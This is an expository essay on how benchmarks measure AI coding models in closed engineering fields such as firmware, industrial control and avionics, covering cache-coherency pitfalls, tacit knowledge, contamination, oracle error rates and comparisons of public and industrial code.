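# Evaluating AI models in fields where expert practice is proprietary and unpublished

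## Closed engineering domains and the knowledge their experts do not publish

A closed domain is a field whose best practice is mostly unpublished, because companies own it, governments restrict it or nobody has written it down. Firmware, industrial control and avionics are closed domains. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set way of scoring the answers, to measure how well AI models program. They build most benchmarks from code and text that anyone can download. In a closed domain, this public material may differ a good deal from the work the benchmark is supposed to represent. A model can then score well with code that a working engineer would reject, or score badly on a task it could do if it had an engineer's documents and advice.

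### A driver that works on one board

*GenAI for Firmware*, an article by the engineering firm Promwad, describes a driver (the code that operates one piece of hardware) that a language model wrote for a sensor. The driver passes its unit tests and runs cleanly on an evaluation board with a Cortex-M4 processor, the sort a hobbyist might buy. The team then moves it to the production processor, a Cortex-M7 with an active data cache, and under load a small, steady fraction of transfers is corrupt. The debug build configures the cache differently and never reproduces the fault.

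The trouble is that there are two routes to the same memory. A data cache is a small, fast store of recently used memory, and the processor looks there first. Direct memory access (DMA) moves data between a peripheral and main memory without involving the processor. So DMA can put fresh sensor readings into main memory while the processor goes on reading old ones from its cache. On these chips the programmer has to prevent this by hand. The chip maker's guide, STMicroelectronics' *How to maintain DCACHE coherency for DMA on STM32 devices*, gives these rules for a buffer in cacheable memory:

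- Before DMA reads a buffer that the processor has filled, clean the cache, which means writing its changes back to main memory.
- Before DMA writes to a buffer, invalidate the cache, which means discarding its copies. Otherwise an old change can land on top of the new data in mid-transfer.
- After DMA has written, invalidate again, so that the processor fetches the new data.

These operations act on whole 32-byte cache lines, so the buffer should also start on a line boundary and not share a line with unrelated data. A chip with no data cache needs none of this, so source code that is correct on such a chip can be wrong on one that has a cache.

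Promwad sells firmware development, and its scenario illustrates a type of failure without naming a project, but such failures do happen. In March 2022 a moderator on the chip maker's forum confirmed a cache coherency fault in the thread *STM32H753XI SDMMC data corruption with IDMA and CPU DCACHE enabled*. *Cache coherency and DMA on ARM*, a guide from the training company Ac6, explains that engineers lose so much time to these faults because they depend on what the cache happens to hold, and because pausing at a breakpoint can hide them by giving pending writes time to finish. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, also had trouble with DMA logic and data alignment and failed in simulation on *HSCO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of designing a chip's hardware and software together.

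None of the cache rules is secret. STMicroelectronics' application note *Level 1 cache on STM32F7 Series and STM32H7 Series* (2018) already gave an example of keeping the two views of memory consistent. Yet the newer guide at first left out the step of invalidating the cache before the transfer. A reader, David Littell, supplied that step in the comments as one of several "hard-won nuggets". He also asked for the advice on alignment, which the guide's author had left out on purpose as too generic. Promwad's own summary of the rules still includes only the invalidation after the transfer.

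### What experts do in four kinds of work

Firmware is the software inside devices such as pumps, battery packs and brake controllers. It runs on a small processor and has fixed deadlines. An interrupt, a hardware signal that makes the processor pause its current task, can arrive almost anywhere in the program. A newcomer who shares a variable between the main program and an interrupt handler marks it "volatile", a C keyword, and does nothing else to protect it. An experienced engineer knows that the keyword only stops the compiler from keeping the value in a register, as Promwad points out, and so blocks the interrupt during the update or uses an operation that cannot be interrupted. The experienced engineer also reads the errata, the manufacturer's list of known faults in the chip.

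A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that runs a machine or a production line. It works in a repeating scan cycle: it reads all its inputs, runs the program once and writes all its outputs. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) gives, for example, a cycle time of 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. Someone used to desktop programming may write a loop that waits for a sensor to change, but the program's copy of the input normally stays the same within a scan, so the loop never ends. A control engineer instead stores the current step in a variable and advances the sequence over successive scans. Engineers often write such programs in Structured Text, a textual language defined in the IEC 61131-3 standard, and little Structured Text code is public.

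A distributed control system runs a whole plant, such as a refinery or a power station, with dozens of controllers and up to hundreds of thousands of sensors and actuators. Its requirements are written in a control narrative, a prose document that describes how the equipment must behave. Koziolek and colleagues, who work for the automation company ABB, quote one that allows acid to flow into a reactor only while the level is between 20% and 90% of capacity. This rule is an interlock, logic that blocks or stops one device because of the state of another. A control engineer builds it from tested blocks in the vendor's library, whereas a newcomer would program it from scratch. The engineer recognises which of about a dozen common control strategies the text implies and connects the blocks to match. Narratives can be inexact, inconsistent and incomplete, so the engineer also has to notice what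 the writer forgot.

Certification authorities accept DO-178C, a standard from the American body RTCA, as a way to show that aircraft software is fit to fly. The standard requires more evidence when a failure would have worse consequences. A newcomer stops when the tests pass, but an avionics engineer must also be able to trace code back to a requirement and forward to the tests that verify it, and must account for code that no requirement explains. Promwad describes a similar demand in industrial control, where a safety assessor asked a team for these links and the team had none for its generated drivers. Promwad estimates that the rework in such cases takes weeks, most of it spent rebuilding the links rather than fixing a DMA bug.

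### Why the practice stays out of the public record

The most obvious reason this knowledge goes unpublished is that companies own it. *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf, 2025), a project of the Fraunhofer research institute and Mitsubishi Electric, reports that manufacturers guard control logic as a trade secret and that operators of critical infrastructure prohibit cloud AI tools that could expose how their plants run. Often the control narrative or code belongs to a customer, and the engineers who know it best have no right to release it. ABB's researchers had many commercial control narratives, but they created ten open ones and added a link to the open-source tool OpenPLC so that others could check the method without seeing ABB's proprietary material.

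Law and security also keep some engineering knowledge unpublished. Under the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations, an engineer generally needs government authorisation to share technical data about military equipment with a foreign national, which can include posting it in a public code repository that foreign nationals can read. A water company has reason not to publish its control logic, because an attacker could use it to work out which interlocks to defeat.

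Some material is available for a fee or with effort. RTCA charges for DO-178C, and the International Electrotechnical Commission charges for IEC 61131-3, so a model's training data may well contain more commentary on the standards than text from them. Vendor manuals are often free but hard to use. Mitsubishi Electric's run to thousands of pages, and Kersting and colleagues found the descriptions too generic to distinguish an instruction from its variant that acts only on a rising signal. They had models write 100 programs each, with and without a system that looked up passages in these documents. GPT-5's programs compiled 56% of the time without it and 87% with it. This suggests that the manuals contained much of what the model lacked, although the assisted version also had a longer prompt full of the vendor's rules, and a program that compiles can still be wrong.

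Manuals can also omit details that engineers need. In *Data coherency with DMA and I2S audio on STM32H7*, forum user Alefal (2023) describes moving an audio project from one STM32 chip to a newer one and getting a receive buffer full of zeros. Turning off the cache, the obvious suspect, changed nothing. Making DMA move 32 bits at a time instead of 16 fixed the problem. Another user then found the rule in the fine print of a manual for related chips, but it was missing from the manual for Alefal's chip.

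The remaining reason is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people use reliably but have not put into words, and sometimes cannot. It would stay unpublished even if every company opened its archives. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi named the idea. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing*, and the better-known version, "we can know more than we can tell", is from *The Tacit Dimension*. A cyclist keeps balance without being able to say how, and may even hold a wrong theory of it. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the list is useless until the student has learned to apply it at the bedside. Polanyi also argued that a skill cannot be fully captured by studying an expert and writing everything down. Motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, but a learner who has practised them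 separately must still discover how to coordinate them.

The sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing among physicists. For *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), he studied seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, and later interviewed the North American groups they had learned from. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran the device in 1968, and it remained classified for two years. Articles followed, but nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a group that already had one running, or exchanged staff with it. Two attempts failed because the teacher "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. The articles fell short partly because of reticence. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article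 is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins recalled the large capacitor in a laser's circuit. The circuit diagram was correct but did not give the length of the wire, and someone working from it naturally put this heavy object on the bench. The lead to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance was too high and the laser did not work. Anyone who had been to another laboratory would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

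Collins admitted that a new, experimental field was an unusually favourable place to look for this effect. He later gave a finer account. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, defined tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on in person but cannot, or do not, set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. He distinguished five kinds:

- *Concealed knowledge* is what someone keeps back, or what a journal has no room for.
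- *Mismatched salience* means that the expert does not realise the learner needs telling, and the learner does not know what to ask.
- *Ostensive knowledge* takes pointing, demonstrating or feeling.
- *Unrecognised knowledge* consists of habits that matter although nobody has noticed that they do.
- *Uncognised knowledge* covers abilities such as forming acceptable sentences in one's own language, which people exercise without knowing how, and which on some views nobody will ever fully explain.

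The chip maker's guide seems to have left out the alignment advice because of mismatched salience, and one comment was enough to fix the omission. Much of what people call tacit knowledge also comes out when the right person asks. Collins studied physicists, so we can't estimate from his work how much firmware or control engineers would reveal.

The engineering case is also harder because missing knowledge is less obvious. The physicists knew when they were missing something because their laser didn't work. The sensor driver seems to work, and it will pass a test written by someone who doesn't know about the cache.

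### How a benchmark is made, and where public material comes in

A benchmark consists of tasks, an oracle and a score, and usually includes a reference solution to each task, which is an answer that the makers accept as correct. The oracle is the test, property, reference trace or judge used to decide whether an output passes, and the score adds up the verdicts. The ground truth is whatever judgment or measurement the makers treat as correct.

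Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used public material to choose the task types, fields and projects for *RealEmbedBench*. They sorted 125 posts from sites such as Stack Overflow and Reddit into task types, then checked the result in interviews with 12 developers. They excluded fields with little open-source code or a heavy reliance on proprietary software, because such fields are less suited to large, reproducible benchmarks. That decision is reasonable, but it excludes the most closed domains. They then ranked GitHub projects by popularity and kept 15 that were still active, including the 3D printer firmware Marlin, which they listed under "industrial automation".

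For the tasks that ask a model to write a function, the reference solution is the function already in the project, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the description from that code. The main score is CodeBLEU, which gives equal weight to four measures of similarity to the reference (two of overlapping word sequences, one of syntax and one of data flow). For the tasks that move code from one operating system to another, Huang and colleagues instead ran about three tests per task, with inputs from DeepSeek-V3.2, and scored models by pass@1, the share of tasks solved on the first attempt. At several stages, people checked whether a description fitted its code or whether two versions of a function did the same thing, but not whether an engineer in the trade would have accepted the original function.

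A benchmark can rely much less on public code. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) uses five control tasks written for the study and runs the resulting firmware on a simulated chip connected to a simulated plant. In the easiest task, a pump must start when a tank's level is below 30, stop above 80 and otherwise stay as it was, and it must switch off if the sensor data are more than a second old. The firmware is graded by hidden tests. In the main condition, GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 runs.

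García-Carrasco and colleagues limit their hidden tests to what the written brief asks for, so that no model fails on a requirement it was not given. This is fair to the models, but it means the tests don't score unstated requirements that an expert would expect the firmware to meet. For example, a plant engineer might want a minimum rest between pump starts to protect the motor. Unless the brief mentions this delay, firmware that includes it scores no better than firmware that doesn't, and could fail if the delay breaks a stated rule.

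### Contamination, missing coverage and amateur oracles

Three different things can go wrong here, and people often run them together.

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It inflates scores because the model can partly recall what it should have worked out. The reference functions in RealEmbedBench come from popular public repositories, so contamination is an obvious risk, and Huang and colleagues kept only recently updated projects partly to reduce it. But the filter applies to whole projects, and a project updated last week can contain functions that nobody has changed for years.

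Coverage is missing when a test has no item on the skill in question. The five control tasks of García-Carrasco and colleagues are sound for what they test, but none of them uses DMA or a data cache, so a model's results on them are no evidence either way about how it would handle the faulty sensor driver.

An oracle that encodes amateur norms is harder to spot, because the benchmark includes the task and the model may never have seen it. Suppose a benchmark asked for a version of the sensor driver for the production part, but its reference solution came from a hobby project for a chip without a cache. If the oracle measures similarity to the reference, a model loses marks for adding the cache operations the production part needs. If the oracle runs tests on the hobby board, the correct and the faulty driver both pass. "Amateur" here describes the standard the code had to meet, since skilled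 professionals contribute to many popular projects. GitHub stars measure popularity, and a project's maintainers may never have had to make its code work on a cached production part or satisfy a safety assessor.

The three problems also have different remedies. New, unpublished tasks address only contamination. A task written last week by someone who has never shipped a product on a cached chip is uncontaminated, but it can still have a wrong answer marked as right. More tasks on more subjects improve coverage. Correcting the oracle requires someone who knows that the cache step belongs there, and most such people work under the confidentiality rules that kept the practice unpublished.

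## What a public test score can and cannot say about closed practice

Suppose a model passes 80% of a public set of firmware tasks, and a company that makes infusion pumps wants to know how much of its own firmware work the model could do. The 80% measures the model's performance on the public tasks, as scored by the test's oracle. Applying that score to the company's work requires several more assumptions, some of which are very hard to check in a closed domain. Educational testers have dealt with the same problem for decades, because they also use exam scores to estimate something they can't observe directly.

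### From a score to a claim

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of the meaning people give a score, not of the test itself. On this view, a firmware benchmark is neither valid nor invalid in itself. Its scores might support the claim that a model writes working drivers for hobby boards, but not the claim that it can program an infusion pump.

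Messick described two main ways a test score can mislead. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the ability, as when a firmware benchmark has no DMA tasks. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than the ability raises or lowers scores. A chemistry exam written in difficult prose gives poor readers lower marks than their knowledge of chemistry deserves, and a reading test gives inflated marks to anyone who already knows the passage. Contamination similarly inflates the score of a model that saw the test items in training.

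Kane (1990) turned this into a procedure in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*. Testers write out the full reasoning from the score to the conclusion, look for its most doubtful assumptions, and collect evidence on those. Kane's example is a college that uses an algebra test to decide who may take calculus. The college plainly assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra, and that the pass mark is set correctly. It also assumes that its remedial course works, which is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with the test. Kane considered hidden assumptions like this particularly troublesome.

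The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapted Kane's method to machine learning. Their version begins once the scores exist. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for people who test doctors in simulations, include the earlier step of turning a performance into a score. Together these give five inferences between a model's code and a company's decision:

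- *Scoring* goes from the code to a verdict. It assumes that the oracle responds to what matters in the code.
- *Generalization* goes from the observed score to the expected score, which is the average the model would get on an endless supply of tasks from the same source. It assumes that the model did not learn from the test tasks, that the tasks are independent draws from that source and that there are enough of them.
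- *Extrapolation* goes from the expected score on one benchmark to performance on other sets of tasks. It assumes that results hold up when the tasks or the metric change.
- *Conceptualization* goes from benchmarks to the job itself. It assumes that the tasks describe the job, represent all its parts and reward what counts as success in it.
- *Decision* goes from performance on the job to an action, such as letting the model write code for a product. It assumes that the action does more good than harm.

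Generalization from the tasks on a test to similar tasks is the inference least affected by a closed domain. With 200 independent tasks and a pass rate of 80%, sampling error is about 5.5 percentage points either way, and benchmark makers can reduce it by writing more tasks. Small tests are much less precise. García-Carrasco and colleagues recorded 14 passes in 15 runs for GPT-5.4. If those runs were independent, the result would be consistent with an expected pass rate anywhere from about 70% to 99%, and the real uncertainty is greater because the runs cover only five tasks.

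Scoring fails when the oracle comes from public code that never had to meet professional requirements. Conceptualization fails because test makers can't confirm that their tasks cover every part of the job unless someone tells them what the parts are. Extrapolation fails in practice because outsiders don't have the private tasks needed for a comparison.

Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss such a comparison in an open field, using ImageNet, a benchmark in which models name the object in a photograph. Researchers built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. Other new image sets gave the same pattern. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better, but that claims about absolute error rates need much more caution. A ranking might be enough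 for a company choosing between two models, but not for one deciding whether a model's code can go into a pump without an engineer rewriting it. The researchers could make this comparison only because photographs are easy to find and ordinary people can label them.

### How often benchmark makers defend their claims

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how the makers of language-model benchmarks handle construct validity. They started from 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model then removed off-topic papers, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts reviewed these by hand and kept 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

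About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, the kind of evidence needed for extrapolation. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare results in 16.0% of the papers. For scoring, 81.3% relied at least partly on an exact match with a stored answer, and 13.0% used human ratings.

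The review also found that 12.3% of benchmarks relied solely on convenience sampling, which means taking tasks from whatever material is readily available. It gives a second figure of 27.0%, which is described in one passage as an addition to the 12.3% and in another as the total, so the share of benchmarks that used convenience sampling at all could be 27% or about 39%. Convenience sampling matters more in closed domains because the readily available material there is the part that nobody had a reason to protect.

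These figures have limits. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (a mean kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Bean and colleagues also warn that they may have missed benchmarks from industrial laboratories and specialised venues, where a benchmark for PLC or avionics code could easily appear. The review therefore describes mainstream academic practice up to 2024 and does not show whether benchmark makers in closed domains do better or worse.

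### When public tasks cover only part of the work

Missing coverage is easier to reason about with numbers. Say that public tasks represent 30% of the work in a field and that a model passes 80% of them. Call its unknown pass rate on the other 70% of the work *x*. Its overall success rate is then

0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × *x* = 0.24 + 0.70*x*.

If the model fails every task outside the public set, its overall success rate is 24%. If it passes all of them, the rate is 94%. The public score can't narrow this range. Econometricians call this partial identification, because the data limit the answer to a range without determining its exact value.

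The interval is 70 points wide because 70% of the work is missing, and a better public score doesn't help. A model that passed every public task would have an interval from 30% to 100%, which is just as wide. Only an assumption about the missing work, or some data on it, makes the interval narrower:

| What is assumed or known about the other 70% of the work | Overall success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% to 94% |
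| The pass rate is the same as on public tasks | 80% |
| The pass rate is no higher than on public tasks | 24% to 80% |
| The pass rate is within 20 points of the public one | 66% to 94% |
| Experts test a part worth 40% of all work, and the model passes half of it | 44% to 74% |

Anyone who quotes the 80% as the model's ability in the field is assuming that the model would have the same pass rate on work that isn't public. The two rates may differ, because the public tasks are not a random sample of all the work. They include only what someone was willing and allowed to release.

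The assumption that private work is no easier for the model looks safer, since the model has probably seen less of it in training. But it could still be wrong. Koziolek and colleagues describe much plant control work as connecting tested blocks from a vendor's library, which might be easier for a model with access to that library than the odd problems people post on forums. The last row of the table is the most trustworthy because it is the only one that depends on new measurements.

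The 30% is uncertain too. If the true coverage could be anything from 20% to 40%, the interval with no further assumptions widens to between 16% and 96%. Someone who knows the whole field has to estimate the coverage and decide whether to measure it as a share of, for example, working time or danger. The interlock that keeps acid out of an overfull reactor may take up very little of an engineer's time but guard against much of the danger.

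### When the oracle passes code that experts would reject

So far the 80% has counted as correct for the tasks it covers. A lenient oracle makes even that doubtful. Epidemiologists have the same trouble when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test, and their formula works here as well. It has four quantities:

- *p* is the share of the model's outputs that experts would accept.
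- *Se*, the sensitivity, is the share of acceptable outputs that the oracle passes.
- *Sp*, the specificity, is the share of unacceptable outputs that the oracle fails.
- *q* is the pass rate that the benchmark reports.

The reported passes consist of good outputs that the oracle rightly passes and bad outputs that it wrongly passes:

*q* = *p* · *Se* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*).

Suppose a model has *p* = 0.60 and the oracle has *Se* = 0.95 and *Sp* = 0.60. Out of 1,000 outputs, experts would accept 600, and the oracle passes 570 of these. It also passes 160 of the 400 that experts would reject, perhaps because it runs on a board without a data cache. The benchmark score is therefore 73% (730 passes) instead of the correct 60%, and experts would reject more than a fifth of the code that passed.

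Someone who knows the oracle's error rates can undo the distortion by solving for *p*:

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) = (0.73 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.33 / 0.55 = 0.60.

The correction makes sense only if *Se* and *Sp* add up to more than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the oracle passes good and bad code at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information.

The answer depends heavily on *Sp*. With the same reported score of 73% and the same *Se*, experts would accept 71% of the outputs if specificity were 0.80, but only 37% if it were 0.40. The benchmark's own results cannot distinguish these cases, because many combinations of *p*, *Se* and *Sp* produce the same *q*. More tasks and runs would only make *q* more precise.

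The missing information must come from experts because both error rates are defined by their verdicts. To estimate *Sp*, the evaluators collect outputs that experts have rejected and calculate the share that the oracle also failed. Even a modest set helps. If experts reject 40 outputs and the oracle fails 24 of them, the estimate of *Sp* is 0.60, with a 95% range of roughly 0.45 to 0.75. For a reported score of 73%, *p* would then be between about 45% and 69%.

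Some statistical methods estimate error rates from the disagreements between several imperfect tests, without any expert verdicts. The simplest assume that the tests make mistakes independently, but two test suites written by people who don't know about cache coherency will both pass the faulty sensor driver, so their agreement doesn't show that the driver works. A measurement, such as a long run under load on the production board, can sometimes replace an expert's verdict, but someone has to know which measurement to make.

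Comparisons between models are somewhat safer. If *Se* and *Sp* are the same for two models, the better one still scores higher, although the error rates above shrink a real gap of 10 points to 5.5. But error rates can differ between models, which can reverse the ranking. For example, experts might accept 70% of a second model's code, but the model habitually adds cache operations that the reference solution lacks, so the oracle fails more of its good code (*Se* = 0.80, *Sp* = 0.70). Its reported score would be 65%, below the 73% of the model whose code experts accept less often.

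The effects of leniency and missing coverage also combine. If the 80% in the coverage example came from an oracle with *Se* = 0.95 and *Sp* = 0.60, experts would accept about 73% of the public outputs, and the interval for the whole field would be 22% to 92%.

### When a score is too low

A strict oracle can instead make the score too low. Suppose again that experts would accept 60% of a model's outputs, but the oracle has *Se* = 0.70 and *Sp* = 0.95. The reported pass rate is then 0.42 + 0.02, or 44%. A test can have this effect if it checks for one particular solution, enforces a requirement missing from the task description, or contains a mistake. Concerns about the quality of the tests in SWE-bench, a popular benchmark of repairs to public Python projects, go back to 2024. ImageNet has a milder form of the problem. About 20% of its images have several plausible labels but only one official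 label, so a model can lose marks for correctly naming another object in the picture.

Formatting requirements can also hide ability. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required structured output such as JSON, and they recommend testing that skill separately and allowing retries. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran into this problem when they compared their results with those of HELM, an earlier large evaluation. The two sets of rankings had a mean correlation of 0.74 on ten benchmarks, but 0.25 on four others where a free-form answer had to match a label exactly. Desai and colleagues attribute the gap to HELM's prompts, which included worked examples while theirs did not. Only three models appeared in both studies, so the exact correlations are not reliable, but the drop was large enough that the researchers removed those four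 benchmarks from their main analysis.

Unlike a strict oracle, missing context lowers *p* itself, so correcting for the oracle's errors won't recover the loss. A control engineer works with the vendor's manuals, the company's library and colleagues who know the plant, while a benchmark often gives the model a few paragraphs. Kersting and colleagues found that access to documents made a large difference to how often GPT-5's programs compiled. A score from a bare prompt may be accurate for someone who uses the model that way, but it understates what the model could do for a company that supplies its own documents. A low public score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do the work.

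### Whether general ability carries over

A defender of public benchmarks can reply that the worry about coverage is excessive because programming skill is general. A model that can reason about memory, follow a specification and debug unfamiliar code should be able to do so in a codebase it has never seen, much as a good engineer can after changing employers. On this view, nobody needs to sample the missing 70% directly, because the public score already measures the ability that the private work requires.

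Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 public benchmarks and compared the rankings. A knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark ranked the models about as similarly as two benchmarks of the same kind did. The researchers also tried to predict which questions each model would get right. Giving each model separate scores for knowledge and reasoning, instead of a single score, improved the predictions by only 0.011 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. Both findings are what one would expect if a broad ability lay behind most of the benchmark results.

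In the same study, however, how benchmarks scored answers (multiple choice, exact match or a language model as judge) predicted the similarity of their rankings better than the concept they were supposed to measure did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. Some of the agreement between public benchmarks may therefore come from their similar construction. Desai and colleagues also left out benchmarks that needed human scoring, had several turns or were not public, and most evaluations in a closed domain would have at least one of these features. Rankings can also correlate when every model lacks the same skill. If all 53 models failed to invalidate the cache, for example, their order on other tasks would not change.

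Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more directly in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. They took seven publicly released models that other groups had trained further on tasks like those in SWE-bench. Django, a web framework, supplies 46% of the tasks in the benchmark's standard version, so the researchers built three new tasks from Django's code: writing a missing method, finishing a half-written one and repairing a broken one. They also used LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained algorithmic problems. If the extra training had improved general skill, it should have helped on these tasks, especially the ones from Django.

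Seven models gained between 13 and 33 points on SWE-bench, but these gains mostly didn't carry over to other tasks. In 28 comparisons on those tasks, the models did worse than their original versions 18 times and better 10 times. One of them, Skywork-SWE, rose from 7.0% to 38.0% on SWE-bench while its score on repairs fell from 47.4% to 41.8%.

The count makes the result look worse than it is. One small model got worse at everything, partly because it stopped following instructions, and without it the tally is 14 to 10. The other six all improved slightly at writing missing methods. All the models were small and open, with at most 32 billion parameters, and each comparison rests on a single run. Shibaev and colleagues accept that a general-purpose model's gains are stronger evidence of real improvement when they span many benchmarks, including ones unrelated to code. Their experiment is therefore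 evidence against transfer when a score comes from practice on one type of task, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that has improved at nearly everything.

Some private knowledge can't transfer, however able the model is. Alefal's audio project failed until DMA moved 32 bits at a time. The chip's manual didn't mention this requirement, and nobody could have deduced it from general principles. A capable model with access to the board might discover it by experiment, as Alefal did, and this would be a benefit of general ability. A benchmark that asks for finished code without any hardware wouldn't measure that benefit.

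To support the transfer argument properly, researchers would have to predict results in a closed field before running the models. They could take a few dozen models with known public scores, write down the pass rate they expect from each on a company's private tasks, and have the company's engineers judge the outputs. The predictions would need to match the models' actual pass rates as well as their ranking. The public and private tasks should share a format so that a difference in results reflects the field. A second comparison should change the format to check that the agreement between predictions and results doesn't depend on it. Tasks that depend on an unpublished fact should be counted separately.

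Cook and Hatala point out that validity evidence strictly applies only to the purpose, setting and group in which it was collected. If public pass rates predicted private ones well for motor controllers, that result would need repeating for avionics before anyone relied on it there. In a field where private pass rates reliably came within 10 points of public ones, though, the interval of 24% to 94% would shrink to between 73% and 87%.

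## How public code differs from industrial code

A model's pass rate on public code is a better guide to its performance on private code if the two kinds of code are alike. Researchers can check how alike they are by comparing the code directly, without running any AI model. People commonly suspect that public code reflects amateur norms, because one person wrote it, it is small, and nobody's safety depended on it. This is hard to test because companies seldom release their code. Some of the most detailed work concerns Simulink.

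### Simulink models

Simulink is a graphical programming environment from MathWorks. Its users build programs from blocks, each of which does one job, such as multiplying a signal by a constant. Engineers in the car, aerospace and medical device industries connect these blocks into a diagram, called a model, and can then generate code from it for a processor.

Boll, Brokhausen and colleagues gathered 1,734 public models from 194 projects for *Characteristics, Potentials, and Limitations of Open Source Simulink Projects for Empirical Research* (2021). Academics had produced 58% of the projects, MathWorks 17% and other companies 13%. The median model had 70 blocks. An expert the researchers consulted, who had spent more than six years developing quality tools for Simulink, put the industrial median at about 1,000. But the expert found the mix of block types similar to that in industrial models,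 and the largest public models were about as big as large industrial ones.

The way people developed the models was less like industrial practice. Of the 35 projects with a full history on GitHub, about half were active for less than 50 days, and most had a single author. According to the expert, industrial projects usually involve more developers, who make more and more changes as a release approaches.

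The gap between 70 and 1,000 blocks is uncertain, because the larger number is one person's estimate and the smaller one depends on how researchers count. In *Replicability Study*, Shrestha, Chowdhury and Csallner (2023) measured almost the same collection again, leaving out library files and any blocks that a model imports from a library, and got a median of 25. They also measured a larger collection, introduced in *SLNET* (2022), with 9,117 models from 2,837 projects, and got a median of 27. The average in that collection was 129 blocks without imported ones and works out at about 460 with them. An earlier paper had reported an average of some 750 blocks at the car parts supplier Delphi, so the public average is between a sixth and three-fifths of Delphi's, depending on whether imported blocks are counted. Industrial models evidently vary a great deal in size too, since another paper described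 "large" automotive models of 3,700 to 73,000 blocks.

Shrestha and colleagues classed 2,635 of 7,876 SLNET models, a third, as configured to generate code. That count reflects only the settings in each file, and nobody may ever have run the code on a device. Boll and colleagues, using a narrower test, had mistakenly found no public model set up for either of the two most common code generators. That surprised their expert, because industrial models usually end up as generated code, and it made the public models look like classroom exercises. Shrestha and colleagues noticed that the published search script didn't match the published result, and Boll's team confirmed a bug and fixed it.

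Shrestha and colleagues also concluded that public models generally follow good practice. MathWorks's industrial customers publish guidelines that advise against algebraic loops, in which a block's output reaches its own input within the same time step, and recommend building large systems from separate models that refer to one another. Only 186 of the SLNET models contained such a loop, but only 139 used references. Both numbers may be low because many of the models are small. More than a quarter have fewer than eight blocks, which leaves little room for a loop and no need for references, so neither number is good evidence of the modellers' skill.

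Benchmark makers can get material much closer to a professional team's work by selecting public projects carefully. *EvoSL* (Shrestha, Boll and colleagues, 2023) collected the full histories of 924 public Simulink projects. Among 36 of those whose models had changed most often, the median duration was 1,207 days and the median number of authors was 11. The study also repeated earlier research on how engineers had changed the models in one company's closed project, and found several of the same patterns in public projects, along with some significant differences. Because the comparison includes only one industrial project, the differences could come from that company's habits rather than from secrecy.

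A more recent thesis, *Bridging the Data Desert* (Boll, 2025), still described a shortage of large, industry-like public models. The work began after an industrial partner withdrew from a research project and took its models with it. Boll argues that public models reflect common practice even where they don't reflect best practice. This is a fair defence of studying them, though the 2021 collection mostly reflected academics' practice.

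### Coding standards and defects in C

MISRA C is a natural yardstick for firmware written in C. Its rules restrict programmers to a safer part of the language. For example, they ban the standard functions for allocating memory while a program runs, because a device could run out of memory during operation. *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role in the Development* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2018) explains that the rules were first aimed at cars and that every industry that writes safety-critical C has since adopted them.

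*A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines* (2021) claims that most C projects have no obligation to comply with the guidelines, and that too many use no coding standard and no static analysis (automatic checking of code without running it). This fits the suspicion about public code, but it is a judgment rather than a measurement, and it covers private projects too.

*Finding 709 Defects in 258 Projects* (2023) reports an average of 2.7 defects per project in open-source embedded software, found with the static analyser CodeQL. Many of the maintainers had probably not run such a tool, or had not acted on its findings. But showing that public firmware is worse than private firmware would require running the same checks on both.

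Comparing the number of rule violations in public and industrial code would miss part of the professional norm, even if the counts matched. MISRA compliance is formally defined and can't be partial, so a hobby project that follows nine-tenths of the rules doesn't comply. A company may break some of the rules and still comply if it documents and justifies each exception, but those documents usually stay inside the company. Comparisons of hardware description code, which engineers use to specify a chip's circuits, face the same obstacle because chip companies rarely release their commercial designs.

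### Structured Text and its dialects

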